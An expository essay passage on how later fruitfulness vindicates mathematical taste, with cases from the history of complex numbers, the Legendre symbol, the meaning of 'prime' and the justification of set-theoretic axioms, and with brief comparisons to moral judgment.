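# Vindication by later fruitfulness in mathematics, and whether moral judgment has an equivalent

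## What does it mean for a judgment to be vindicated later?

Mathematicians back a definition, adopt an axiom or spend years on a conjecture before they know whether anything will come of it. The later results provide a partial check on the original judgment. It is much less clear whether moral judgments face a similar check. The question has some practical importance now that people ask AI systems for evaluations that nobody can mark against an answer key.

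### The case of the complex numbers

Complex numbers have the form a + b√−1, and mathematicians distrusted them for a long time. In the *Ars Magna*, a treatise on equations from 1545, Girolamo Cardano considered how to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40. No two ordinary numbers will do, but Cardano applied the usual method anyway and got 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. These add up to 10, and multiplying them as though √−15 were a number gives 25 − (−15), which is 40. The philosophical case study *Incomplete Understanding of Complex Numbers* recounts that he called such things impossible quantities and dismissed the exercise, calling it "as refined as it is useless".

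A better reason to take them seriously came from cubic equations. For x³ = px + q, the formula that Cardano published in the same book is

x = ∛(q/2 + w) + ∛(q/2 − w), where w = √((q/2)² − (p/3)³).

Take x³ = 15x + 4. Here (q/2)² is 4 and (p/3)³ is 125, so w is √−121 and the formula seems to break down. Yet the equation has a perfectly good solution, x = 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. Rafael Bombelli, an engineer whose *L'Algebra* appeared in 1572, found a way from the one to the other. In the version that Merino (2006), in *A Short History of Complex Numbers*, gives, Bombelli supposed that ∛(2 + √−121) has the form a + b√−1 and worked out that a = 2 and b = 1. The other cube root is then 2 − √−1. Add the two, and the impossible parts cancel and leave 4. (The printed book is less dramatic. Curtin, Sandifer and Stoudt (1996), in *Rafael Bombelli's L'Algebra*, found that when Bombelli reaches this equation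 he simply states that x = 4, presumably because he had explained such calculations earlier.)

According to La Nave, in *Bombelli and L'Algebra*, Bombelli did not regard square roots of negatives as numbers in his manuscript of 1550, but he had changed his mind by the time he published twenty-two years later. La Nave discusses the change in LaNave and Margolin's *LaNave interviewed by Margolin* (2007). Cardano and his contemporaries thought that a number needed a geometrical representation, and nobody, including Bombelli, could draw √−121. But Bombelli wanted every cubic to have a solution, he could calculate with the new roots, and he saw a use for them in trisecting an angle.

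Other people took longer. In the seventeenth century Descartes called the roots "imaginary", meaning that no quantity corresponds to them. Mathematicians eventually accepted them because they helped to prove things about real numbers. A small example is De Moivre's formula, which states that (cos θ + i sin θ)ⁿ = cos nθ + i sin nθ, where i is √−1. Setting n = 3, multiplying out the left side and comparing the parts without i gives cos 3θ = cos³θ − 3 cos θ sin²θ, which contains no imaginary number. Sometimes imaginary numbers can't be avoided. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1843 that if a cubic with rational coefficients has three real solutions, none of them rational, then no formula using only real square roots, cube roots and so on can express them. Around 1900 Paul Painlevé wrote, in a passage that Short traces in *Quotation of Paul Painlevé*, that between two truths about real numbers "the easiest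 and shortest path quite often passes through the complex domain".

### Taste, fruitfulness and ground truth

Bombelli's attachment to these numbers showed *mathematical taste*. This is a mathematician's judgment, made without proof, that a concept, axiom, conjecture or problem is worth pursuing. Taste is partly preference, but the essay *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* (2026) defines it as a learned and partly tacit model for predicting which directions will prove fruitful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) similarly ties taste in science to long-term impact. If taste is a prediction, nobody can fully confirm it until the results are known.

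*Fruitfulness* is the degree to which an idea leads to further results, explanations or methods that are themselves of value. Counting consequences doesn't measure this, because, as Tappenden points out in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, any theorem has infinitely many, and most are as dull as the step from A to "A and A". Tappenden's benchmark for a significant consequence is that it helps answer a "why?" question that mathematicians care about, though Tappenden doesn't think explanation is all there is to it. In *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao (2007) lists twenty-one qualities that "good" might mean, including taste, and sees no obvious way to rank them on one scale. Many are hard to measure except with hindsight. But Tao observes that mathematics that is good in one of these ways tends to produce more that is good in the others, and tentatively conjectures that a single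 notion of quality may underlie them.

*Ground truth* is an accepted correct answer used to score a judgment. Proofs come close to having it, because a referee or a computer can check each step, but taste has nothing similar. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes an experiment in which mathematicians gave AI systems problems that they had solved but not yet published. The organisers can assess the resulting proofs, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Where ground truth is missing, the next best thing is a *downstream test*, a later outcome that can count for or against an earlier judgment.

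### Three things a later success might vindicate

Mathematicians exercise taste in conjectures, concepts and axioms, and what could count as getting it right differs for each. A proof or a counterexample can settle a conjecture. A concept is neither true nor false, so its definition can at best pick out something worth talking about. Axioms are harder to classify because they are statements that mathematicians adopt without proof. Any support for them beyond self-evidence has to come from their consequences (philosophers call this extrinsic justification).

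Later events can vindicate somebody by showing that a claim is true, that an idea was worth pursuing, or that the person has reliable judgment. Any of these can be true without the others, so it is not enough to say that somebody was vindicated.

Mathematical work is quite often valuable even when part of it is wrong. In the 1930s Paul Erdős and Pál Turán made several conjectures about when a set of whole numbers must contain long evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Felix Behrend refuted the most ambitious of them with a counterexample. Endre Szemerédi proved another, and a lemma from his proof about very large networks had many unexpected uses elsewhere. Tao, who tells this history, credits Erdős and Turán with good taste for pursuing the question, and that credit does not depend on every conjecture having been true. When Tao and Ben Green later proved that the prime numbers contain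 evenly spaced runs of any length, they used a construction from a paper that its authors had retracted over an unrelated error and only later repaired.

The history of complex numbers, too, mainly confirmed the worth of the idea. Augustin-Louis Cauchy began the theory of complex functions in 1814, and by 1847 the usefulness of complex numbers was hardly in doubt. Yet Merino notes that Cauchy still rejected the symbol √−1 that year, on the grounds that nobody knew what it meant, and constructed the numbers from polynomials instead.

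A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), separates the reliability of a judge from the content of the claim. One person sees the results of 99 coin flips, recites them, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and the first 99 turn out right. Both make the same claim about the last toss, but most of us would bet only on the second person's word. The odds against calling 99 fair tosses by luck are roughly 6 × 10²⁹ to one, so the success is strong evidence that the second person has a reliable method, even if nobody can say what it is.

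Evidence about the judge is arguably the most useful kind, because it also bears on judgments that no one can check yet. It is also the hardest to establish. Bombelli was right about one thing, but others may well have spent twenty-two years on a notion that went nowhere, and historians have little reason to write about them. To learn whether someone has good taste, we need their whole record, including the misses.

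### Four conditions for a downstream test

How much a later outcome can tell us depends on how far it meets four conditions:

1. The judgment came before the outcome.
2. The outcome could have gone against the judgment.
3. People can recognise the outcome without relying on the judgment under test.
4. The outcome did not come about merely because people acted on the judgment.

A forecast of rain for tomorrow meets all four conditions about as well as anything does. The forecaster commits tonight, the day may stay dry, anyone can check whether it rained, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Buying a young wine because a critic expects it to age well is a messier case, and closer to the situation in mathematics.

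Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a hypothesis was proposed before or after the evidence for it was known. In the nineteenth century William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such coincidences impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", arguing that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground gives the hypothesis its weight. Colin Howson's example of an urn at least partly supports the doubters. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as the share drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built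 to fit them.

Whether a judgment came before or after the events that bear it out may matter little to whether it is true, but it matters a great deal to whether we should trust the person who made it. Someone who explains on Tuesday why it rained on Monday may be right about the meteorology, but has given no sign of being able to forecast. Likewise, a mathematician who says a theory was bound to succeed, but only after it has, has given no sign of being able to tell in advance which theories will.

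Karl Popper argued that confirmations should count only when they result from risky predictions, ones that might well have failed. "It will rain sooner or later" carries no risk. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" carries some, because about thirty in every hundred such days should be wet, even though no single day can refute the forecast. Judgments of taste tend to fail Popper's test because they set no date. "This idea will prove fruitful" is compatible with any number of barren years. But a deadline may pass before a good idea has proved fruitful. Anyone who had assessed Bombelli's imaginary numbers in 1637, the year of Descartes's *Géométrie*, would have judged them a curiosity.

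**Independence.** If the critic who recommended the wine reads the label fifteen years later, takes a sip and pronounces it superb, this adds little, because the second verdict comes from the same palate as the first. A blind tasting by other people would be stronger evidence. Bombelli's calculation can be checked very independently, since a reader who thought √−121 was nonsense could still put 4 into the equation and see that it balances. Fruitfulness in general is a less independent test, because deciding which results are valuable takes taste. It is more independent when the new idea answers questions that people were already asking without it, as complex numbers did for the cubic.

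**Self-fulfilment.** When a critic's favourite wines sell for more, it is partly because buyers listen to the critic, so prices are a flawed measure of the critic's judgment. Robert Parker usually published his grades for young Bordeaux wines in the spring, before the producers set their prices, but his 2003 grades came out only in the autumn, after the prices were fixed. *The Impact of Gurus* (Hadj Ali, Lecocq and Visser, 2008) uses this change in timing to estimate that the grades themselves added an average of €2.80 to the price of a bottle.

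An eminent mathematician who calls a field promising can likewise direct students, money and journal pages towards it, and papers will follow. The fourth condition includes the word "merely" because no idea bears fruit unless somebody works on it, and Bombelli had to act on his own hunch to get anywhere. But his enthusiasm had no effect on whether those two cube roots add up to 4.

### What would make a moral judgment right?

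Moral judgments raise a prior difficulty, because philosophers disagree about what it would mean for one to be right. Suppose a doctor judges, against most colleagues, that it is wrong to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the doctor is right if concealment really is wrong, even if nobody ever agreed. Anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths, but they disagree among themselves about what being right involves. Constructivists count a judgment as right if it would survive a suitable process of reasoning, such as *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. Expressivists think that the doctor is voicing an attitude, and that to call the judgment right is to share that attitude,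 perhaps after checking that it withstands better information. Error theorists hold that no moral judgment is true, though even they can ask whether honesty with patients served the ends that people had in mind.

Nearly all of these philosophers can make some use of a later test. Suppose that hospitals adopt the doctor's rule, as what Mill would have called an experiment in living, and that years afterwards patients and families are glad of it, including many who had opposed it. A realist can treat this as fallible evidence that the judgment was true all along, but needs some reason to think that later approval tracks the moral facts. For a constructivist or an expressivist, it is a sign that the judgment holds up under experience, which is closer to what they think being right consists in. They can observe the relevant outcome more directly, but acting on the judgment can itself produce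 the approval, since people who grow up under a rule often come to like it whatever its merits.

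## How do later results justify a concept or an axiom?

Mathematicians often speak of finding the right definition, and they treat this as an advance in knowledge, even though a definition cannot turn out to be false. Tappenden cites Michael Spivak's remark that Stokes' theorem, a central result of advanced calculus, is trivial because its terms have been properly defined. Most of the work went into the definitions, and the benefit came later, when the theorem followed easily from them and led to many further results.

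### What makes a definition fruitful?

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the logician Gottlob Frege proposed testing whether a definition is fruitful by asking whether any proof would have a gap without it. If none would, the definition is worthless.

Taken literally, this condemns nearly every definition. "Even number" is short for "whole number divisible by 2", and a proof could use the longer phrase every time without losing anything. Frege presumably meant something less literal. He distinguished definitions that merely combine features we could already name from those that draw a new boundary, and gave the continuity of a function as an example of the second, fruitful kind. He wrote that the consequences lie in such a definition as a plant lies in its seed, not as beams lie in a house. On this reading, a definition is justified if people would not have found or understood the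 proofs without it. Tappenden notes that Frege left only hints of a theory.

In the 1940s Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which in the words of Österblom's thesis *Broadening Explication* (2025) is roughly to replace a concept with "a similar but more theoretically useful concept". Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word used to cover whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. The narrower concept is more useful because zoologists can make many more general statements about the animals it covers than about all those the everyday word covered. Carnap therefore measured a concept's fruitfulness by how many general laws it appears in, or how many theorems for a concept in logic or mathematics.

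The word "many" is a problem because trivial laws about fish are as easy to multiply as trivial consequences of a theorem, so Carnap needs a way to exclude them. The philosopher Mark Pinder offers one by treating a concept as fruitful to the extent that it helps theorists reach the goals relevant to their inquiry, which depend on the context. A zoologist who studies anatomy does better with the narrow concept of a fish, while an official who tracks what boats take from the sea may do better with the old one. This fits Brun's (2016) description of explication as re-engineering concepts for a given purpose.

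Pinder's account also allows a concept to be tested later, provided that people state the goal beforehand. If they can choose the goal afterwards, almost any concept will turn out to have served some purpose.

### The Legendre symbol

Tappenden examines a piece of notation from the arithmetic of remainders that looks like a mere convenience. Dividing the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 by 7 leaves remainders of 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 are squares "modulo 7", while 3, 5 and 6 are not.

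For two different odd primes p and q, the law of quadratic reciprocity connects two seemingly unrelated questions, whether p is a square modulo q and whether q is a square modulo p. The answers are the same unless p and q both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite.

The primes 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, so exactly one of them should be a square modulo the other. Indeed, 3 is not a square modulo 7, but 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and 1 is a square. The prime 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so 3 should be a square modulo 5 if and only if 5 is a square modulo 3. The nonzero squares modulo 5 are 1 and 4, so 3 is not a square modulo 5. Dividing 5 by 3 leaves remainder 2, which is not a square modulo 3.

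Leonhard Euler conjectured the law from cases like these, decades before Carl Friedrich Gauss proved it. Gauss eventually found eight proofs, and Tappenden cites a list that had reached 221. Mathematicians kept looking for new proofs because the early ones showed that the law was true but didn't explain why.

The law is awkward to state because it has an exception built in. Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced a symbol, written (n/p), that tidies it up. It has nothing to do with fractions. For an odd prime p,

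- (n/p) = 1 if n is a square modulo p and p does not divide n;
- (n/p) = −1 if n is not a square modulo p;
- (n/p) = 0 if p divides n.

The law then fits on one line, with no exception:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7 the exponent is 2 × 6 ÷ 4 = 3, so the right-hand side is −1, and the left-hand side is (−1)(+1) = −1. The symbol shortens proofs as well as statements. Gauss's first proof had eight cases, and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight extension of the symbol to reduce them to two.

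But Legendre may have only moved the separate cases into the definition, without unifying them. Tappenden illustrates this worry with a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, which we could produce just by defining a word for anything that is either one. Philosophers tend to be suspicious of concepts defined with an "or", and Legendre's definition has three clauses.

Tappenden argues that we cannot tell from a definition's wording whether it is artificial, and have to see how the thing it defines behaves. The symbol turns out to be multiplicative, meaning that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p), which makes it useful for calculation. For example, to find out whether 21 is a square modulo 101, we write (21/101) = (3/101)(7/101). Because 101 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, reciprocity lets us swap the top and bottom numbers in both symbols. Dividing 101 by 3 leaves 2, which is not a square modulo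 3, so (101/3) = −1. Dividing it by 7 leaves 3, which is not a square modulo 7, so (101/7) = −1 too. The product is 1, so 21 is a square modulo 101, as 18² = 324 = 3 × 101 + 21 confirms.

Legendre thus "reifies this concept, and makes it into an object of independent study", in the words of Steven Weintraub, quoted in *Introducing the Legendre Symbol*.

The better evidence took more than a century to arrive. If there is a law for squares, there may also be laws for cubes, fourth powers and higher powers. To handle fourth powers, Gauss had to enlarge the whole numbers to include numbers of the form a + bi. Others enlarged them further, and in 1900 David Hilbert put the most general law of reciprocity ninth on his list of problems. Emil Artin's solution, from the 1920s, uses a function that assigns to each prime p, with a few exceptions, a symmetry of an enlarged number system. For squares,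 the enlarged system consists of the fractions together with √q or √−q, depending on q. It has just two symmetries that leave the fractions alone. One changes nothing, and the other swaps the new square root with its negative. Artin's function assigns p the first symmetry when (p/q) is 1 and the second when (p/q) is −1, so the values that had looked like arbitrary labels correspond to the two symmetries.

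Tappenden grants that any function is a special case of countless more general ones, if we are willing to contrive them. But mathematicians developed the general theory because they wanted to understand higher powers, not to accommodate Legendre's symbol, and the theory could easily have had no place for it. This makes it a good test of a concept by its later results, though recognising the proper generalisations still takes some taste. Passing the test vindicates the concept but is little evidence of Legendre's foresight. He seems to have wanted a shorter formula, and his proof of the law relied on an assumption about primes that he could not prove.

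### Why "prime" changed its meaning

At school we learn that a prime is a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes have a second property, which is that if a prime divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. For example, 3 divides 4 × 15, and it divides 15. But 6 lacks this property, since it divides 4 × 15 but neither 4 nor 15. An ordinary whole number greater than 1 has one property exactly when it has the other, so either could serve as the definition of a prime.

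They come apart among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Here 6 has two factorisations:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

The number 2 still cannot be factored into smaller numbers. Let the size of a + b√−5 be a² + 5b². The size of a product is the product of the sizes, and 2 has size 4, so if 2 were a product of two numbers of smaller size, each would have size 2. But a² + 5b² is never 2. By the school definition (allowing for minus signs), 2 is therefore a prime. Yet 2 divides (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), which is 6, without dividing either factor, because half of either factor is not a number of the permitted form.

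Number theorists reserved the name "prime" for numbers that, whenever they divide a product, divide at least one of its factors. They called numbers that merely cannot be broken down "irreducible". Tappenden explains that the most significant facts about primes turn out to depend on the property about products. One such fact is that every whole number greater than 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. If a number has two factorisations into primes, any prime in the first divides the whole of the second. By the property about products, it divides one of the primes there, and so must be equal to it. We can then cancel the pair and repeat until nothing is left. The school definition, that a prime cannot be broken down, does not by itself justify the step from dividing the product to dividing one of its primes. The property about products therefore comes close to meeting Frege's demand on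 a definition, since a proof that people care about fails without it.

None of this corrected any earlier belief about 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are prime on either definition. Euler and Gauss had many true beliefs about primes without the new definition. Tappenden borrows Hilary Putnam's comparison with kinetic energy, which physicists defined as ½mv² until relativity led them to a different formula. We can say that they changed the meaning of the term or that they learned something about kinetic energy. It doesn't matter much which, as long as we recognise that they knew more afterwards. With "prime", mathematicians learned which of two properties had explained the facts about primes all along. They could not have learned this by studying whole numbers alone.

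### Russell and Gödel on judging axioms by their consequences

Axioms, unlike definitions, raise a question about truth. Most mathematicians work, knowingly or not, within ZFC, a list of axioms about sets that Ernst Zermelo started in 1908 and that Abraham Fraenkel and others completed. The best-known question ZFC leaves open is the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture of 1878 that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable, meaning that its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, or as large as the set of all real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. To settle such questions, mathematicians need new axioms, which they will have to accept without proof.

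In 1907 Bertrand Russell argued that later results had always justified axioms. He held that theorems mostly support axioms, though people usually think of the support as running the other way. We are surer that two sheep and two more make four than we are of any principle of logic from which a philosopher might derive it, so if a principle yields that sum, we have a reason to believe the principle. Heron's *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues* traces the idea from this "regressive method" to the present. The method resembles the way physicists come to accept a law because known observations follow from it. It also resembles reflective equilibrium in ethics, though we are much surer of sums than of moral judgments.

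Russell used the method to defend his axiom of reducibility, a technical assumption he needed to recover ordinary mathematics from his system of logic. The axiom did yield that mathematics, but in the second edition of *Principia Mathematica*, in 1925, he conceded that its justification was purely pragmatic and that nobody could rest content with it. Later logicians got the same mathematics from other axioms. Known theorems can be grounds for rejecting a system that fails to yield them, but not for choosing between two systems that both yield them.

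Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, quote Mary Tiles, who calls it circular to justify the foundations of mathematics by propositions that are supposed to rest on them. William Tait compares the approach to declaring that Euclidean space contains points at infinity because geometers find them useful. Tiles's objection is serious for anyone who thinks we need set theory to be sure of arithmetic, but Russell did not think so. Tait's is harder to dismiss, because an assumption can be useful without being true of the thing we meant to describe.

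Gödel tried to say more exactly what sort of success could justify an axiom. In 1947 he wrote that we might accept an axiom with no intuitive appeal if it was fruitful, and above all if it had "verifiable" consequences. He meant results that mathematicians can prove without the new axiom, but whose proofs are much simpler and easier to find with it. The axiom should also let mathematicians condense many proofs into one.

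Patrick Dehornoy's work on braids is an example. A braid is a set of strands that cross over and under one another, and mathematicians multiply two braids by joining them end to end. Barton and colleagues recount that the study of a very strong assumption about infinite sets led to theorems about braids, which Dehornoy then proved in ZFC alone. He compared the assumption's role to that of physics when it suggests a statement that mathematicians later prove. Barton and colleagues say that although ZFC assumes less, the stronger theory is still useful after the theorems have ordinary proofs, because it shows how the results are connected and how someone would come to think of them.

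However, every axiom that is consistent with ZFC passes this kind of test, including axioms that contradict each other. ZFC cannot refute any consequence of such an axiom, so it proves every consequence that it can decide. A long run of verified consequences is therefore good evidence that an axiom is consistent, but it doesn't show which of two consistent rivals is true. Choosing between them depends on the rest of Gödel's criterion, simpler and more unified proofs, which is a matter of judgment.

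### The axiom of choice

The axiom of choice is the statement that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. Russell illustrated it with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. We can pick one shoe from each pair by a rule, such as "take the left one", but we have no such rule for the socks, so we rely on the axiom to guarantee that a selection exists.

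Zermelo made the axiom of choice explicit in 1904 to prove that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which each non-empty part has a first member. The proof caused an uproar. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, describes two arguments Zermelo gave in his defence in 1908. He argued that the axiom was self-evident, since mathematicians had been using it for years without noticing. Those who had done so included Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, who were among its severest critics. He also argued that mathematics needed the axiom, and listed seven theorems and problems that he thought nobody could handle without it.

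The removal of the axiom of choice from one textbook served as something like an experiment. B. L. van der Waerden's influential *Modern Algebra*, published in 1930, used the axiom freely, but Dutch colleagues persuaded him to remove it from the second edition in 1937. Other algebraists protested so strongly at what was left that he restored the axiom and all its consequences in the third edition of 1950.

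The episode shows that algebra as people practised it needed the axiom. It is weaker evidence that the axiom is true, because nobody could independently check the theorems that were lost without it. Anyone who doubted the axiom in 1937 had the same reason to doubt those theorems, so they were not verifiable consequences by Gödel's standard.

Philosophers call Zermelo's appeal to usefulness an extrinsic justification and his appeal to self-evidence an intrinsic one. Barton and colleagues doubt that we can separate the two, since Zermelo took the axiom's successful use in so many fields as a sign that it was self-evident. Maddy agrees that the two are more entangled here than anywhere else, and points out that even the plainest axioms of ZFC had extrinsic support from the start. In a later book, *Defending the Axioms* (2011), she suggests that intuitions about sets are valuable only insofar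 as they go along with mathematical benefits. If she is right, the blurred line between the two kinds of justification does little harm, because both depend on those benefits.

### Large cardinals and infinite games

Since the 1960s the main candidates for new axioms have been assertions that certain infinite sets exist, so large that ZFC cannot prove there are any. Set theorists call their sizes large cardinals. A measurable cardinal, for instance, is the size of a set whose subsets we can sort into "big" and "small" according to a few rules. The whole set is big, and any subset with one member is small. If a subset is small, the rest of the set is big, and vice versa. If we take fewer big subsets than the set has members, the members they all share form a big subset. The set of natural numbers allows such a sorting, and the axiom is that some uncountable set does too.

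Maddy says that the persuasive evidence for measurable cardinals is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from their consequences. She finds unreliable the kind of argument which holds that it would be a strange accident if the set of natural numbers were the only infinite set with the property that defines these cardinals. 2 is the only even prime, and nobody concludes from this that there must be another.

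For about twenty years, this was the only kind of evidence for a rival candidate axiom. The axiom concerns a game in which two players take turns naming natural numbers forever. Before they start, they fix a set of infinite sequences. The first player wins if the sequence they produce belongs to the set, and otherwise the second player wins. The game is *determined* if one of them has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does.

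In a finite game without draws, one player always has a winning strategy, as we can show by working backwards from the last move. An infinite game has no last move, and the axiom of choice implies that some infinite games are not determined, meaning that neither player has a winning strategy. But nobody can explicitly describe, by ordinary means, a set that produces such a game. Set theorists therefore considered an axiom restricted to the projective sets. These are the sets we can get by starting with sets built in simple steps from intervals and their counterparts in higher dimensions, then taking the shadow of a set on a line or plane, or everything outside that shadow, any finite number of times. They include practically every set of real numbers that comes up in ordinary analysis. *Projective determinacy* is the axiom that every game on a projective set is determined.

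In plain words, it settles that sets of real numbers with a reasonably explicit description are well behaved. Each of them has a definite length (possibly zero or infinite), whereas the axiom of choice yields sets so scattered that we can't assign them one without contradiction. Nor can any of them be a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis. A game that Morton Davis analysed in 1964 shows why. The first player names any finite string of 0s and 1s, the second player adds a single digit, and they continue in this way for ever. The first player wins if the whole sequence is in the set. If the first player has a winning strategy, the second is still free to choose 0 or 1 at every turn. Different choices produce different sequences, and all of them lie in the set, so the set is as large as the set of all real numbers. Davis proved that if it is the second player who has the winning strategy,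 the set is countable. Once the game is determined, there is no room for a size in between. (The hypothesis itself stays open, because there are many sets that are not projective.)

In *Believing the Axioms. II* (1988), Maddy quotes several leading advocates of this axiom who deny having any direct intuition in its favour and rest their case on its consequences. She sorts the evidence that set theorists cite into ten kinds, including prediction, simpler proofs of old theorems, and unexpected links between theories. All ten have counterparts in natural science. She admits that she cannot explain why such evidence should lead to the truth, and adds that philosophers of science have not explained this for science either.

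Some of the evidence for determinacy came from Donald Martin's attempt to refute it. Martin had discovered that the axiom has a surprising consequence for Turing degrees, which rank infinite sequences by how hard they are to compute. The degrees at or above a given degree form a cone, and determinacy implies that any set of degrees (within the range that the axiom covers) either contains a cone or misses one entirely. Barton and colleagues quote Martin recalling that he was certain a contradiction was close. After five years of working on degrees, he knew a great many sets of them, and he began to check them one by one. For each set he checked, he could prove from ZFC alone that it contained a cone or missed one.

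This was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, and Martin, who tested it, expected it to fail. Strictly, the result showed only that he had found no contradiction in determinacy. But the result also drew attention to cones, which nobody had been studying and which soon became important in the theory of degrees.

Determinacy is about games played with numbers, while large cardinals are about very large infinities, and people had proposed them for different reasons. In the 1980s, Martin and John Steel, building on work by Hugh Woodin, derived projective determinacy from large cardinals. Conversely, determinacy implies that there are smaller universes of sets that contain comparable cardinals. Maddy counts this connection as evidence for both. It makes it less likely that either is an arbitrary invention, although two ideas can be closely connected without being true.

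### A productive axiom that many set theorists reject

If set theorists judged axioms by how many questions they settle, they would probably have adopted the axiom V = L long ago. V is the universe of all sets. L is a universe of sets that Gödel described in 1938, built up in stages, with each stage admitting only those sets that a formula can define from what is already there. V = L is the claim that there are no sets outside L.

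V = L implies the continuum hypothesis and settles many other questions that ZFC leaves open. Gödel proved that if the other axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when V = L is added. No large cardinal axiom has such a guarantee. Gödel at first thought that V = L might complete the axioms in a natural way, but by 1944 he had changed his mind, and many set theorists now regard it as false.

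Critics of the axiom V = L object that it is restrictive. On the usual idea of a set, any collection of numbers counts, whether or not someone can define it, but V = L excludes collections that have no definition of the right form. In 1961 Dana Scott proved that it also rules out measurable cardinals. Those who accept measurable cardinals can still keep every theorem that follows from V = L as a theorem about L, which they regard as a small part of the universe of sets.

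Some of the answers also look wrong to them. The axiom of choice implies that there are sets of real numbers without a length, and set theorists accept these because they seem far beyond anything we could describe. Under V = L, such a set appears only a couple of levels up the hierarchy of projective sets. In 1925 Nikolai Lusin asked whether every uncountable set at the first level has a subset of a certain regular kind, and wrote that "we do not know and will never know". V = L implies that the answer is no, and the existence of measurable cardinals implies that it is yes. Both axioms settle Lusin's question, so settling it cannot count in favour of one over the other.

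V = L and projective determinacy also differ in the quality of the proofs they give. By the 1930s mathematicians knew that reduction, a useful property, holds for one type of set at the first level of the projective sets and for the complementary type at the second. (A type has the property if we can trim any two overlapping sets of that type to sets of the same type that don't overlap but have the same union.) ZFC doesn't determine what happens from the third level on. Under V = L the property stays with the same type from the second level on, whereas under projective determinacy it keeps alternating. Maddy reports that most of those who had a view in 1967, including Gödel, expected it to alternate. Yiannis Moschovakis had an argument for this, with a gap he felt sure somebody could fill. Within a year or so, determinacy filled it. The new argument also gives a new proof of the classical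 theorem at the first level, where it needs only games that ZFC already proves to be determined. The proofs from V = L don't improve our understanding of the older results in this way.

As with the Legendre symbol, a general theory incorporated an old result and explained it. But the evidence here is less independent, because nobody can check in ZFC whether the property alternates at the third level, and Maddy concedes that part of the appeal is that a zigzag looks more natural when it continues. She also says that the opinions she reports are those of the Cabal, a seminar of set theorists who worked on determinacy and large cardinals. Others have supported V = L because it is simple and safe and answers so much, and she grants that the charge that it gives answers "in the wrong direction" is debatable.

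The continuum hypothesis also shows why counting an axiom's consequences can mislead. Wacław Sierpiński derived 82 propositions from it in a book, while its negation, on its own, was not known to settle any of them. But Maddy notes that 79 of the 82, suitably adapted, also follow from a different axiom combined with the *negation* of the hypothesis, so most of them did not depend on the hypothesis.

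### How much of this is opinion?

If counting is not the standard, somebody has to judge which consequences are worth having. Barton and colleagues think this is a problem for extrinsic justification, because almost any serious axiom is successful by some measure. Unrestricted determinacy, for example, makes every set of real numbers well behaved, but it contradicts the axiom of choice, which is fruitful too. They also cite an experiment by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein, who showed mathematicians a proof from a collection of supposedly ideal proofs without revealing where it came from. The participants rated it on qualities grouped under aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. In each group, some people rated the proof high and others low, and neither their field nor their seniority seemed to predict their ratings.

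In *Defending the Axioms* Maddy maintains that judgments of mathematical depth are not subjective. Any fondness she has for a certain sort of theorem does not make an axiom an effective means to a mathematical goal. The experiment doesn't refute this, because it concerned a single proof, whereas set theorists assess an axiom over decades and by hundreds of results. People can also disagree about a question that has a right answer. Still, if experts differ so much over one page of mathematics, we should not put much trust in any one expert's sense that an axiom is deep.

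Barton and colleagues would rather ask which axioms best explain the mathematics we already accept, and they treat successful predictions like Martin's as a sign of a good explanation. Heron objects that we have no account of how an axiom explains a theorem. Philosophers have studied what makes one proof more explanatory than another, but that is a different question. In Heron's view, axioms are really justified by the theoretical virtues, the general qualities that make one theory better than another, in science as in mathematics. Heron then argues, against Maddy, that comparisons between axioms are partly subjective. For example, two set theorists might agree that V = L is simpler and safer than a large cardinal axiom but allows fewer sets, and still disagree about which to adopt because one of them cares more about safety. Heron thinks that if such comparisons are subjective, some mathematical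 questions may have no answer that anyone could establish.

Maddy could reply, in line with her remark about means and goals, that choosing a goal is subjective but whether an axiom achieves it is a question of fact. Pinder makes much the same division for concepts. The division works best when the goal is older than the axiom. Lusin and his contemporaries wanted a theory of projective sets in the 1920s, some forty years before anyone proposed determinacy. Number theorists wanted to understand reciprocity long before Artin. A set theorist in 1925 could have written down what a satisfactory theory of projective sets should do, and projective determinacy would have met most of those requirements. But V = L would have equally satisfied a set theorist who wanted only answers and did not mind which.

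## Does fruitfulness show that a conjecture is true?

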